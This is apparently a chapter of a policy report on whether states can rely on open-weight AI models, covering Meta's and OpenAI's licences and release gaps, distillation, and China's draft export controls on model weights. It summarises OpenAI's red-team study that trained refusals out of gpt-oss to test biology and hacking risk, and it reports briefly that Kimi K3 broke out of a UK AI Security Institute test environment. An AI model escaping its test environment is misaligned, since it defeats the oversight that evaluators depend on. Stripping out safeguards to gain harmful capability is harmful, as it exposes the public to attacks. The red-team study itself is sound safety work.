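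Yet four months after Wang said this, Meta published the weights of a later version of the same model, Muse Spark Open. Meta says that it gave this version extra safety training, that the model met the company's thresholds for release, and that a full evaluation report will follow. The training may have worked, though people who hold the weights can usually remove it by fine-tuning. Or releasing the model may have become less risky because other developers' open models had caught up. Meta made this second kind of argument in the Glimmer card, judging Glimmer unlikely to enable new threats because the model scored below larger open-weight models on tests of biological and chemical knowledge.

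By that reasoning, what Meta considers safe to release depends partly on what Chinese developers have already released. If they stopped releasing models, Meta would find its next release harder to justify on safety grounds and would have less reason to compete. American and Chinese open-weight models are therefore not fully independent sources of supply, so each is a less reliable backup for a state that loses the other.

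Money explains at least as much. The 2024 letter argued that Meta could give its models away because it did not sell access to them. By 2026 it was selling access, and it expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. A company in that position has little reason to keep giving away its best product.

Zuckerberg made the case for returning to open releases in a 6,500-word essay in August. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models should be the best in the world. He opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove the hurdles facing American ones, such as limits on training data. He had individual users in mind rather than governments. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he complained that other labs built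 AI mostly for companies, governments and other institutions, and warned that if those labs led, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals".

In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a developer who advises companies on AI, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offered a kinder, commercial explanation in which the cost of running hosted models had jumped and businesses wanted to control their own models.

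The commercial explanations fit the sequence of events better than the safety explanation alone, since Meta became generous again when it was behind and wanted developers back. That motive helps states only while Meta is behind, and it will weaken if Wonder turns out to be as good as Meta says. Releases also face a new formal check. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

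### What the licences can do

Llama 4's licence includes the acceptable use policy, so a user who breaks the policy breaks the licence. Meta may then end the agreement, and the user must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials", according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. Meta relies on the user to do this, and if a foreign defence ministry refuses, Meta can do little but sue in California, where the licence requires disputes to be heard.

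Meta also cannot easily punish such a ministry by withholding the next model. Once the weights are on public sites, anyone can pass them on, so the only sure way to keep a model from one army is to keep it from everybody. Meta did that in April 2026 for other reasons. To do it as a sanction against a single state, Meta would have to give up every outside user, a large sacrifice to enforce one line in a use policy. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that.

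A contractor such as Lilt is in a different position from a state because it has assets a court can reach, suppliers it needs to stay on good terms with and customers whose lawyers read licences. If its government client wants something the licence forbids, it will probably refuse or ask Meta for an exception. A state can therefore ignore the terms if it does its own engineering, but if it relies on private firms, it is bound by whatever terms they accept.

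A clause in the Llama 4 policy withholds the rights to use and modify its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta has released two Llama 4 models, and the clause covers both because they are multimodal. It exempts end users of products that contain the models. When Meta first said, in 2024, that it would hold multimodal models back from Europe, it blamed unpredictable European regulation.

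The wording mentions individuals and companies but not governments. A French ministry might therefore be free to download Llama 4, although a cautious lawyer would want written confirmation. A French contractor could not legally build the ministry a system on the model, but an American contractor could, and the ministry could then use the product as an end user. This steers European public money towards foreign suppliers, whether or not Meta intended it, and seems inconsistent with Meta's offer of Llama to France, Germany and the EU institutions five months later.

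The new Muse licence no longer singles out Europeans, as far as Riley's account goes. Anyone may adapt the model and ship it inside their own software for free, provided the product carries a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* adds that this figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, and that the rule also covers selling the outputs of derived models. The new threshold is low enough to affect an ordinary regional cloud company, whereas Llama's old limit of 700 million users affected only giants.

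A ministry without a large data centre might ask a local cloud company to run Muse Spark Open for it. If the company earns $60 million a year, it is over the licence's revenue threshold and needs Meta's permission. Meta can refuse, or a government that regulates Meta can order it to. The ministry then cannot lawfully use the model through that company, even though anyone can download the weights. The threshold would not apply if the ministry ran the model on its own machines, because it would not be selling anything. The hosts that Meta named at the launch already have the model, but nearly all of them are American, so a state that fears an American cut-off gains little by renting from them.

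The threshold lets Meta refuse one customer without refusing everyone, which it could not do with Llama. This is less useful to Meta because the ministry has alternatives. It could use Glimmer, whose licence has no such threshold, or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's, which any cloud company may host.

The Muse licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses, as Llama 4's policy did. Meta's announcement mentions no exception for American or allied armed forces like the one it made for Llama. Without one, an allied army that built its systems on Llama with Meta's permission would need new permission to move them to Muse Spark Open. It could stay on Llama 4 in the meantime, and Meta has given no sign of withdrawing the permission it has already granted.

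That army's copy of Llama 4 still works as it did in April 2025, but any plan that assumed Meta would release a better Llama every few months no longer holds. Meta's record since then is a poor basis for a new plan.

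## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the other new Western suppliers

Four months into the gap in Meta's releases, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the weights of two language models under the name gpt-oss. Llama users who wanted another American model no longer had to wait for Meta. Nvidia, Google, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab and the French company Mistral also publish weights, so a state that falls out with one Western developer can turn to several others. These alternatives help a great deal if the other developers keep publishing and no single decision can stop them all.

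### The release of 5 August 2025

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced new ones in March 2025, but in July the company postponed them indefinitely over security concerns, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. It released them on 5 August.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model uses 4 of the 128 blocks in each layer, so it uses only about 5 billion weights per token. OpenAI also rounded most of the weights so that each takes up little more than half a byte. As a result, the larger model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller on a computer with 16 gigabytes, according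 to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). A ministry could try the smaller model on a laptop it already owns.

The gpt-oss licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change, sell and host the models, subject to a separate usage policy. Unlike the licence for Muse Spark Open, it has no revenue threshold, so a ministry can rent the models from any cloud company that offers them. OpenAI named governments among the intended users, and AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, was an early partner.

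OpenAI compared the models with o3-mini and o4-mini, two small hosted models it was selling at the time. All four are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini and matched or exceeded o4-mini in competition programming, general problem solving and tool use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release, makes a weaker claim, placing the model close behind o4-mini. The card also reports results that matter more to a foreign ministry than programming scores.

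| Test (results in %) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, average of 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Exam questions in French | 80.2 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| Exam questions in Swahili | 60.7 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Exam questions in Yoruba | 50.1 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 6.7 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly | 91.4 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
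| User attempts to override the operator's instructions that failed | 63.9 | 78.0 | 91.7 |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on mostly English text. In French, gpt-oss-120b scores only slightly below o4-mini, but in Swahili it scores nine points lower, so a Kenyan ministry working in Swahili would lose more by choosing it than a French one would. Both models answered the factual questions without web search, and their scores show that neither should be relied on to answer from memory. The last row matters for any public service, because a ministry that tells its chatbot to discuss only tax needs it to obey when users try to override that instruction. OpenAI notes that holders can fine-tune the models to resist such attempts, but the ministry would have to do that work itself.

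The models' knowledge ends in June 2024, 14 months before their release. OpenAI did not release the training data and described it only in general terms. It also withheld the base model, the version that exists before instruction training. That makes the models' knowledge harder to update, because continued pretraining normally starts from a base model. Holders of gpt-oss have only the assistant version, and the experiment that trained new facts into a Llama already tuned as an assistant damaged its general performance.

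Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025). The final training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The billions must cover far more than these two models, but a state that wanted to make its own gpt-oss would probably still find the chips easier to get than the knowledge.

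### How OpenAI judged the release safe

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) and sets a threshold called High for each. A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories. That result alone did little to show that the model was safe to release, because anyone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing.

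*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it could keep its general abilities. Then they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Many governments fit that description, so the study is also a fair estimate of what a state could do with gpt-oss against OpenAI's wishes.

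The biology version scored lower than o3, a stronger hosted model, on every internal biology test but one, where it scored a point higher. The hacking version also fell short of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology version generally did better than three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but by small margins. The real margins were probably smaller, since Wallace and colleagues gave the Chinese models neither the extra training nor the browser. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 most urgent.

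This is a more serious test than most open releases get, but it measured what an attacker could do in August 2025. Training methods have improved since then, and the weights are still public.

One can object that OpenAI could be this open only because gpt-oss was less capable than its best models. Much of the evidence supports the objection. When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and the first version of GPT-5 is dated two days after the gpt-oss release. Altman had also seen a commercial use for a modest open model. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Willison (2026) posted it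 on his blog. It is nearly three years older than gpt-oss, so it is weak evidence of the motive in 2025.

gpt-oss-120b was close to a model OpenAI was still charging for, so the sacrifice in quality was modest at first, though it grew later. The comparison with other open models gets easier to pass as those models improve, but the High level stays fixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at a still higher level, Critical, for cybersecurity. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For models like that, OpenAI relies on safeguards it runs itself, which it cannot apply to a model file on somebody else's server. Unless it changes its rules, any open successor to gpt-oss will have to be much weaker than the models it sells.

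### Military contractors try gpt-oss

Much military software has to run on servers with no outside connection or on a laptop in the field, and for years OpenAI had no modern model that could run there. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a November 2025 WIRED article described strong interest in gpt-oss among American forces and their contractors, who wanted models they could run offline and adapt.

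Early trials had mixed results. Vendors told WIRED that gpt-oss lagged behind competing models in the abilities they wanted, though they were glad to have the option. gpt-oss reads only text, but Lilt, the translation contractor that had been using Llama and Gemma, also handles images and audio. EdgeRunner, a start-up that builds offline AI for soldiers, had more success by fine-tuning the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. It reported that the fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most settings of four military tests, but it had written the tests itself, so they may have favoured its model. EdgeRunner used the same method as the ChatBIT researchers, with sixteen times as much data and a much newer base model.

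A contractor with the weights on its own server can also keep using the model during a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though it may depend on the developer again when it needs a better model.

Palantir, which runs the Maven intelligence platform, has made a similar arrangement with the American chip maker Nvidia. The two companies announced an engine for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models inside systems controlled by US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, the agencies own the resulting weights. An agency that fine-tunes Nemotron on its own records can therefore keep the fine-tuned model if it stops working with Palantir. It would still depend on Nvidia for new versions of Nemotron and need someone to maintain the engine.

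### Sixteen months without a successor

OpenAI has not released another general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss. In April 2026 it still described gpt-oss-120b as its most advanced open model on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish weights. Neither its release index from July to early November nor the list of recent launches in its *Product News and Updates*, which runs to 10 November, includes an open-weight model. By early December gpt-oss was 16 months old, as old as Llama 4 was when Meta released its next open-weight model. In those 16 months OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 on its own servers.

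OpenAI did release two narrow tools. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models, released that October, that judge whether a message breaks a written policy. A ministry could use one as the classifier that a self-hosted service otherwise lacks. A 2026 model called Privacy Filter finds personal data in documents so that an office can remove it. OpenAI made the safeguard models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and neither tool replaces gpt-oss.

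OpenAI also offers no debugging or hands-on help to people who run gpt-oss. It refers problems with an inference engine to its maintainers.

A single generation of open weights is still useful, because a state can keep running it after comparable hosted models are shut down. OpenAI shut down o3-mini and o4-mini, the models it had compared gpt-oss with, on 23 October 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI will shut down the stronger o3 on 11 December. Any version a customer has fine-tuned stops working on the same day as its base model, though the company normally gives six months' notice. A ministry that built a service on o4-mini in August 2025 has had to move it to another model, while one that chose gpt-oss-120b can keep using that model for as long as it is good enough.

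gpt-oss may stay useful for years for sorting letters, but for much less time in work that depends on current facts, because its knowledge is now about 30 months old and other models have become better at using documents. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B made better use of web search. A state that planned on a series of OpenAI releases now has to switch developers and redo its testing and fine-tuning. It would have been wiser to budget for one model and not count on a successor.

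### The other Western suppliers

| Supplier | Country | Open-weight models | Main concern for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss, August 2025 | No general-purpose successor |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | The same company sells the chips |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling, July 2026 | One generation so far; Chinese model used in training |
| Google | United States | Gemma | Google also sells a closed model, Gemini |
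| Mistral | France | Several | The only one of the five based outside the United States |

Meta is the sixth, with Muse Spark Open. The suppliers' reasons for publishing differ, and those reasons are a state's best guide to whether the releases will continue. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it gains whenever more people run models on their own machines. Meta had a similar reason until it began selling access to its models. Google and OpenAI already sell hosted models that a strong free model would undercut.

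Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is the newest of the six. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 15 July 2026 and the same Apache 2.0 licence as gpt-oss. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text. It has 975 billion weights, and a smaller version has 276 billion. According to the Atlantic Council, Inkling was at its release the largest and strongest open-weight model from a Western laboratory, but still weaker than the best Chinese ones.

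None of this gives a state the means to continue without the developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. But Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Anyone with enough chips could train that model again.

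### Suppliers that learn from one another

The six suppliers are not six fully independent sources. After pretraining, Thinking Machines Lab began turning Inkling into an assistant by training it on examples written by other open-weight models. One of those models was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Raschka, who writes about model design. Weijin Research (2026) points out in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design also borrows from DeepSeek's V3.

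The Atlantic Council explains why an American company would distill a Chinese model. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading American laboratories forbid distillation in their terms of service. Western developers of open models obey these terms, while Chinese developers face little effective enforcement if they don't comply. The Western developers then distill the Chinese models, and so learn indirectly from American models they are not allowed to distill themselves.

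If Chinese developers stopped publishing, Inkling would be unaffected, because its training on Kimi's output is already finished. The next version would need another model to generate its starting examples. The loss might be small, since an older Inkling could generate them, and most of Inkling's computing after pretraining went into reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much the loss would delay or weaken the next version.

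Chinese releases also helped gpt-oss pass its safety review. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. These two models confirmed for OpenAI that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Without them, the case for release would have been harder to make, much as it would have been for Meta's Glimmer a year later.

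### The letter of July 2026

The suppliers have a common interest in US policy on open-weight models. In July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on Chinese ones, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose it (Fortune, 2026). He shared a letter that Meta and Microsoft had also signed. OpenAI soon appeared on a longer list of signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Mistral, Palantir and EdgeRunner. Washington decided against a ban, according to Mozilla.

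Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights keep customers from getting locked into one provider. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders against AI-equipped hackers need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. They also ask policymakers not to confuse misappropriation with ordinary distillation, which is how Inkling got its start.

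The letter should not reassure foreign states much. It is about American leadership and American customers, and no signatory promises to release anything. When OpenAI signed, its newest general-purpose open model was almost a year old.

### What one more supplier changes

A new supplier matters to a refused state if it lowers the cost of switching. That cost has two parts, the work of moving and the loss from using a weaker model, and the state will choose whichever willing supplier makes the sum smallest:

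cost of switching = min over willing suppliers (cost of moving + loss from a weaker model)

This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars over three years, for a state that has built its services on one American developer's models.

| Alternative | Cost of moving | Loss from a weaker model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American supplier | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| French supplier | 12 | 13 | 25 |
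| New American supplier | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Before the new supplier arrives, the developer can impose a cost of at most 25 million by refusing the state, assuming that staying and building cost more. Afterwards it can impose at most 15 million. The other developers lose leverage over their own users in the same way. If the newcomer's model had been much worse, with a loss of 20 million, its arrival would have changed nothing, because the French supplier would still have been the better choice. The 12 million cost of moving remains however many suppliers there are, unless the state prepares by keeping its test questions and training examples ready to use on another model.

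Suppose instead that the US government orders every American developer to stop supplying the state. The state loses both the new supplier and the old one, and the cost returns to 25 million. A cheap newcomer could even leave the state worse off if it drives the French supplier out of business or discourages others from starting, as Altman hoped in 2022. His idea seems to have had little effect, because many developers have published open models since then.

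Supply can also stop without an order. Meta and OpenAI each went 16 months or more without releasing a new general-purpose open model, for their own reasons, and the two gaps overlapped for a year. Users could switch during that time largely because Chinese developers kept publishing. A state worried mainly about the US government would gain little from a sixth American supplier but a lot from a second strong supplier outside the United States.

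## China's draft export controls on model weights

The strongest suppliers outside the United States are Chinese, and in October 2026 their government proposed requiring licenses to export their best models, including the weights. Under the draft, the government would let open releases through almost automatically, so the rules may change little at first. But they would give it a legal means of stopping those releases.

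### The leading open-weight models are Chinese

Alibaba's Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba's main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the phone maker Xiaomi. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, users liked them more for being free, cheap to run and good enough than for being the best, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

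The best Chinese models are now much better than good enough. The table shows results on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, from Alibaba's launch charts for its newest model. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reproduces the charts.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 75.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | 75.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 75.2 |
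| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Open | 69.3 |

Moonshot's tests had similar results. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks in a computer's command line, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

In the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many developers' models. They had led its rankings for 29 straight weeks, according to a People's Daily article, Xinhua's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). OpenRouter's customers use hosted copies, so the figure shows demand for Chinese models but not how many people run them on their own machines.

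Most ministries would find it hard to run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. Even at half a byte per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes, more than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold in fast memory. A ministry could instead rent the model from a local cloud company, but Moonshot's licence, like Meta's, requires any such company earning more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement.

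### Alibaba's reversals

From late 2025 Alibaba published the weights of smaller Qwen models but not those of its flagship. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, told the World AI Conference that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to a translation posted on Hacker News. The same month Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The timing suggests that the speech had some influence, but it is the only evidence.

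The change lasted one generation. On 16 November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max only as a hosted model, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but gave no sizes, licence or date.

The proposed export controls probably did not force Alibaba's decision. They would make licences easy to get for open releases, and Moonshot had published a larger model 12 days earlier. Alibaba may have worried about misuse by hackers, or may have wanted to sell access to its best model.

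A ministry that built its services on Qwen3.8-Max now has a model that scores 6.4 points below Alibaba's newest on the DeepSWE test. If it has the hardware, it could recover nearly all of that difference by switching to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Alibaba's decision causes it little trouble beyond the work of switching. The Chinese government, however, could stop every Chinese developer from exporting model weights at once.

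### From private talks to a public draft

Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said the discussions covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software.

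The report also described a stricter proposal, not government policy, that Chinese legal experts had discussed at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay off the public internet or inside China.

The result was Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October. It proposes 40 additions to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. In recent years the government has mostly used the catalogue for fields such as rare earths and battery materials, where other countries depend on Chinese production, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

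Twenty-three of the 40 additions concern AI. Among these, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited and 17 restricted items in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited items include tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, and high-performance AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems. The restricted items include tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation of Chinese and minority languages above a set quality.

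The entry on the "core technology" of large models matters most for foreign users of open-weight models. It covers the weights, unfinished versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

### Three tests, any one of which is enough

The core technology of a model becomes restricted under the following rule:

restricted if (training used at least 10^26 operations) or (the model has at least 2 trillion weights) or (the model ranks in a global top ten)

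An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so no Chinese model known in October meets this test.

ChinaTalk counted four models that the size test already covers, each with more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The test suits Chinese developers, who are short of chips and build large mixture-of-experts models, because a count of operations makes such models look weaker than they are. A developer could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights, but the controls would still cover a model that ranks highly.

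The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, inside and outside China, and to measures that include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. On a strict reading, a top-ten place on one narrow list would be enough to restrict a model. The test uses a model's rank at the time of export, so a model can leave the restricted group just because newer ones overtake it.

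### The separate rules on training data

Two other entries depend on the model's training data. Chinese law has a category of "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The law treats "core data" as more sensitive still. The draft would prohibit exporting models that companies train on China's core data and offer as services, and would require a licence to export those trained on its important data.

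Important data does not count if it is lawfully public. It also does not count if it makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, does not substantially improve core research capabilities in its field, and is not reproduced by the model, provided the developer takes safeguards. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data under the second exception. A model that qualifies for either exception is still subject to the three tests.

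Some news reports combined these entries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described the restriction as covering models that were trained on important data and also either have 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank in the top ten. An Associated Press story, KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, kept them separate. On Bloomberg's reading, a developer could freely publish a model of any size if it was not trained on important data, but under the draft, size alone is enough to require a licence.

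The rule on core data may give Chinese officials more control. They could block a model's release by deciding that it had been trained on core data, and outsiders could not check the claim because they cannot see the training data.

### Three models under the draft

The proposed controls do not cover weights that are already public, or any other AI technology that its developer has made public by open release or in a published paper. The table applies the rules to Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and a hypothetical smaller model that ranks ninth on one coding leaderboard, assuming that the developers used no core data.

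| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| At least 10^26 training operations? | No | No | No |
| At least 2 trillion weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| In a global top ten? | Probably, on some list | Probably, on some list | Yes |
| Core technology restricted? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence needed for weights already public? | No | No | No |
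| Licence needed for a successor just as large and highly ranked? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the draft, a ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 would still hold its copy legally. But Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor of the same size, or to give the ministry unpublished material such as the training code or an unfinished version that is easier to retrain. The draft could therefore restrict help with existing models as well as the supply of new ones.

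The size threshold will also cover more models each year unless the ministries raise it. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion, and notes that developers have a reason to publish before the rule becomes final.

### Easy licences for open releases

The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for several kinds of export of restricted AI technology, including open releases and joint research abroad. It expects these exports to go ahead almost as soon as a company files for them, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Other deliveries of the same model are treated differently.

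| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software query a hosted model | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| As newly published open weights | Export, with an automatic licence promised |
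| As unpublished weights on the user's own servers | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |

An ordinary licence requires two reviews. Before serious negotiations start, the Chinese company must ask local officials for permission, and they have up to 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it must apply again, and the ministry has 15 more business days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). If a foreign government wanted Alibaba to install Qwen4-Max on a closed government network, the two reviews could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations, and either could end in a refusal.

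The rules are most relaxed for hosted models, which a foreign state can lose access to overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June. This makes commercial sense for China because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its technology.

### The registration duty

The licensing rules are only a draft, but since 16 October exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the owner under foreign control. It also covers exports already under way on that date. Companies judge for themselves whether a planned export is covered. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty.

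The registration form has fields for the recipient, the user and the end use, and for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Registration is not a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal say its purpose is to gather information and guard against risk. But it gives officials a record of who wants Chinese models and for what, which they would need if they later decided to refuse some recipients.

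The first companies registered quickly, and the interim duty has not stopped open releases. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), even though the model is well above the size threshold.

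The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had published no final version by early December. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the announcement as a consultation draft.

### Weaker hacking skills in new releases

Chinese developers have also started to limit what their models can do. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced offensive cyber abilities. The reductions followed the proposed export ban on AI attack tools, but developers had other reasons for caution. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

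Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, the released model solves 81 per cent of a hard set of security problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions.

This matters to network defenders, who must keep up with attackers' tools. Finding a flaw to repair it takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit. Ding and Anderson write that the new Chinese models are better at defence, but a government that wanted to search its own systems for unknown flaws would still prefer the unrestricted Kimi. The government could fine-tune its copy on hacking problems, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, but it would have to supply the training material that Moonshot left out.

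Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing such material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not a perfect one. Removing it can also leave a state that depends on Chinese models with an open release that arrives on time but lacks an ability the state needs.

### Is Beijing closing the tap?

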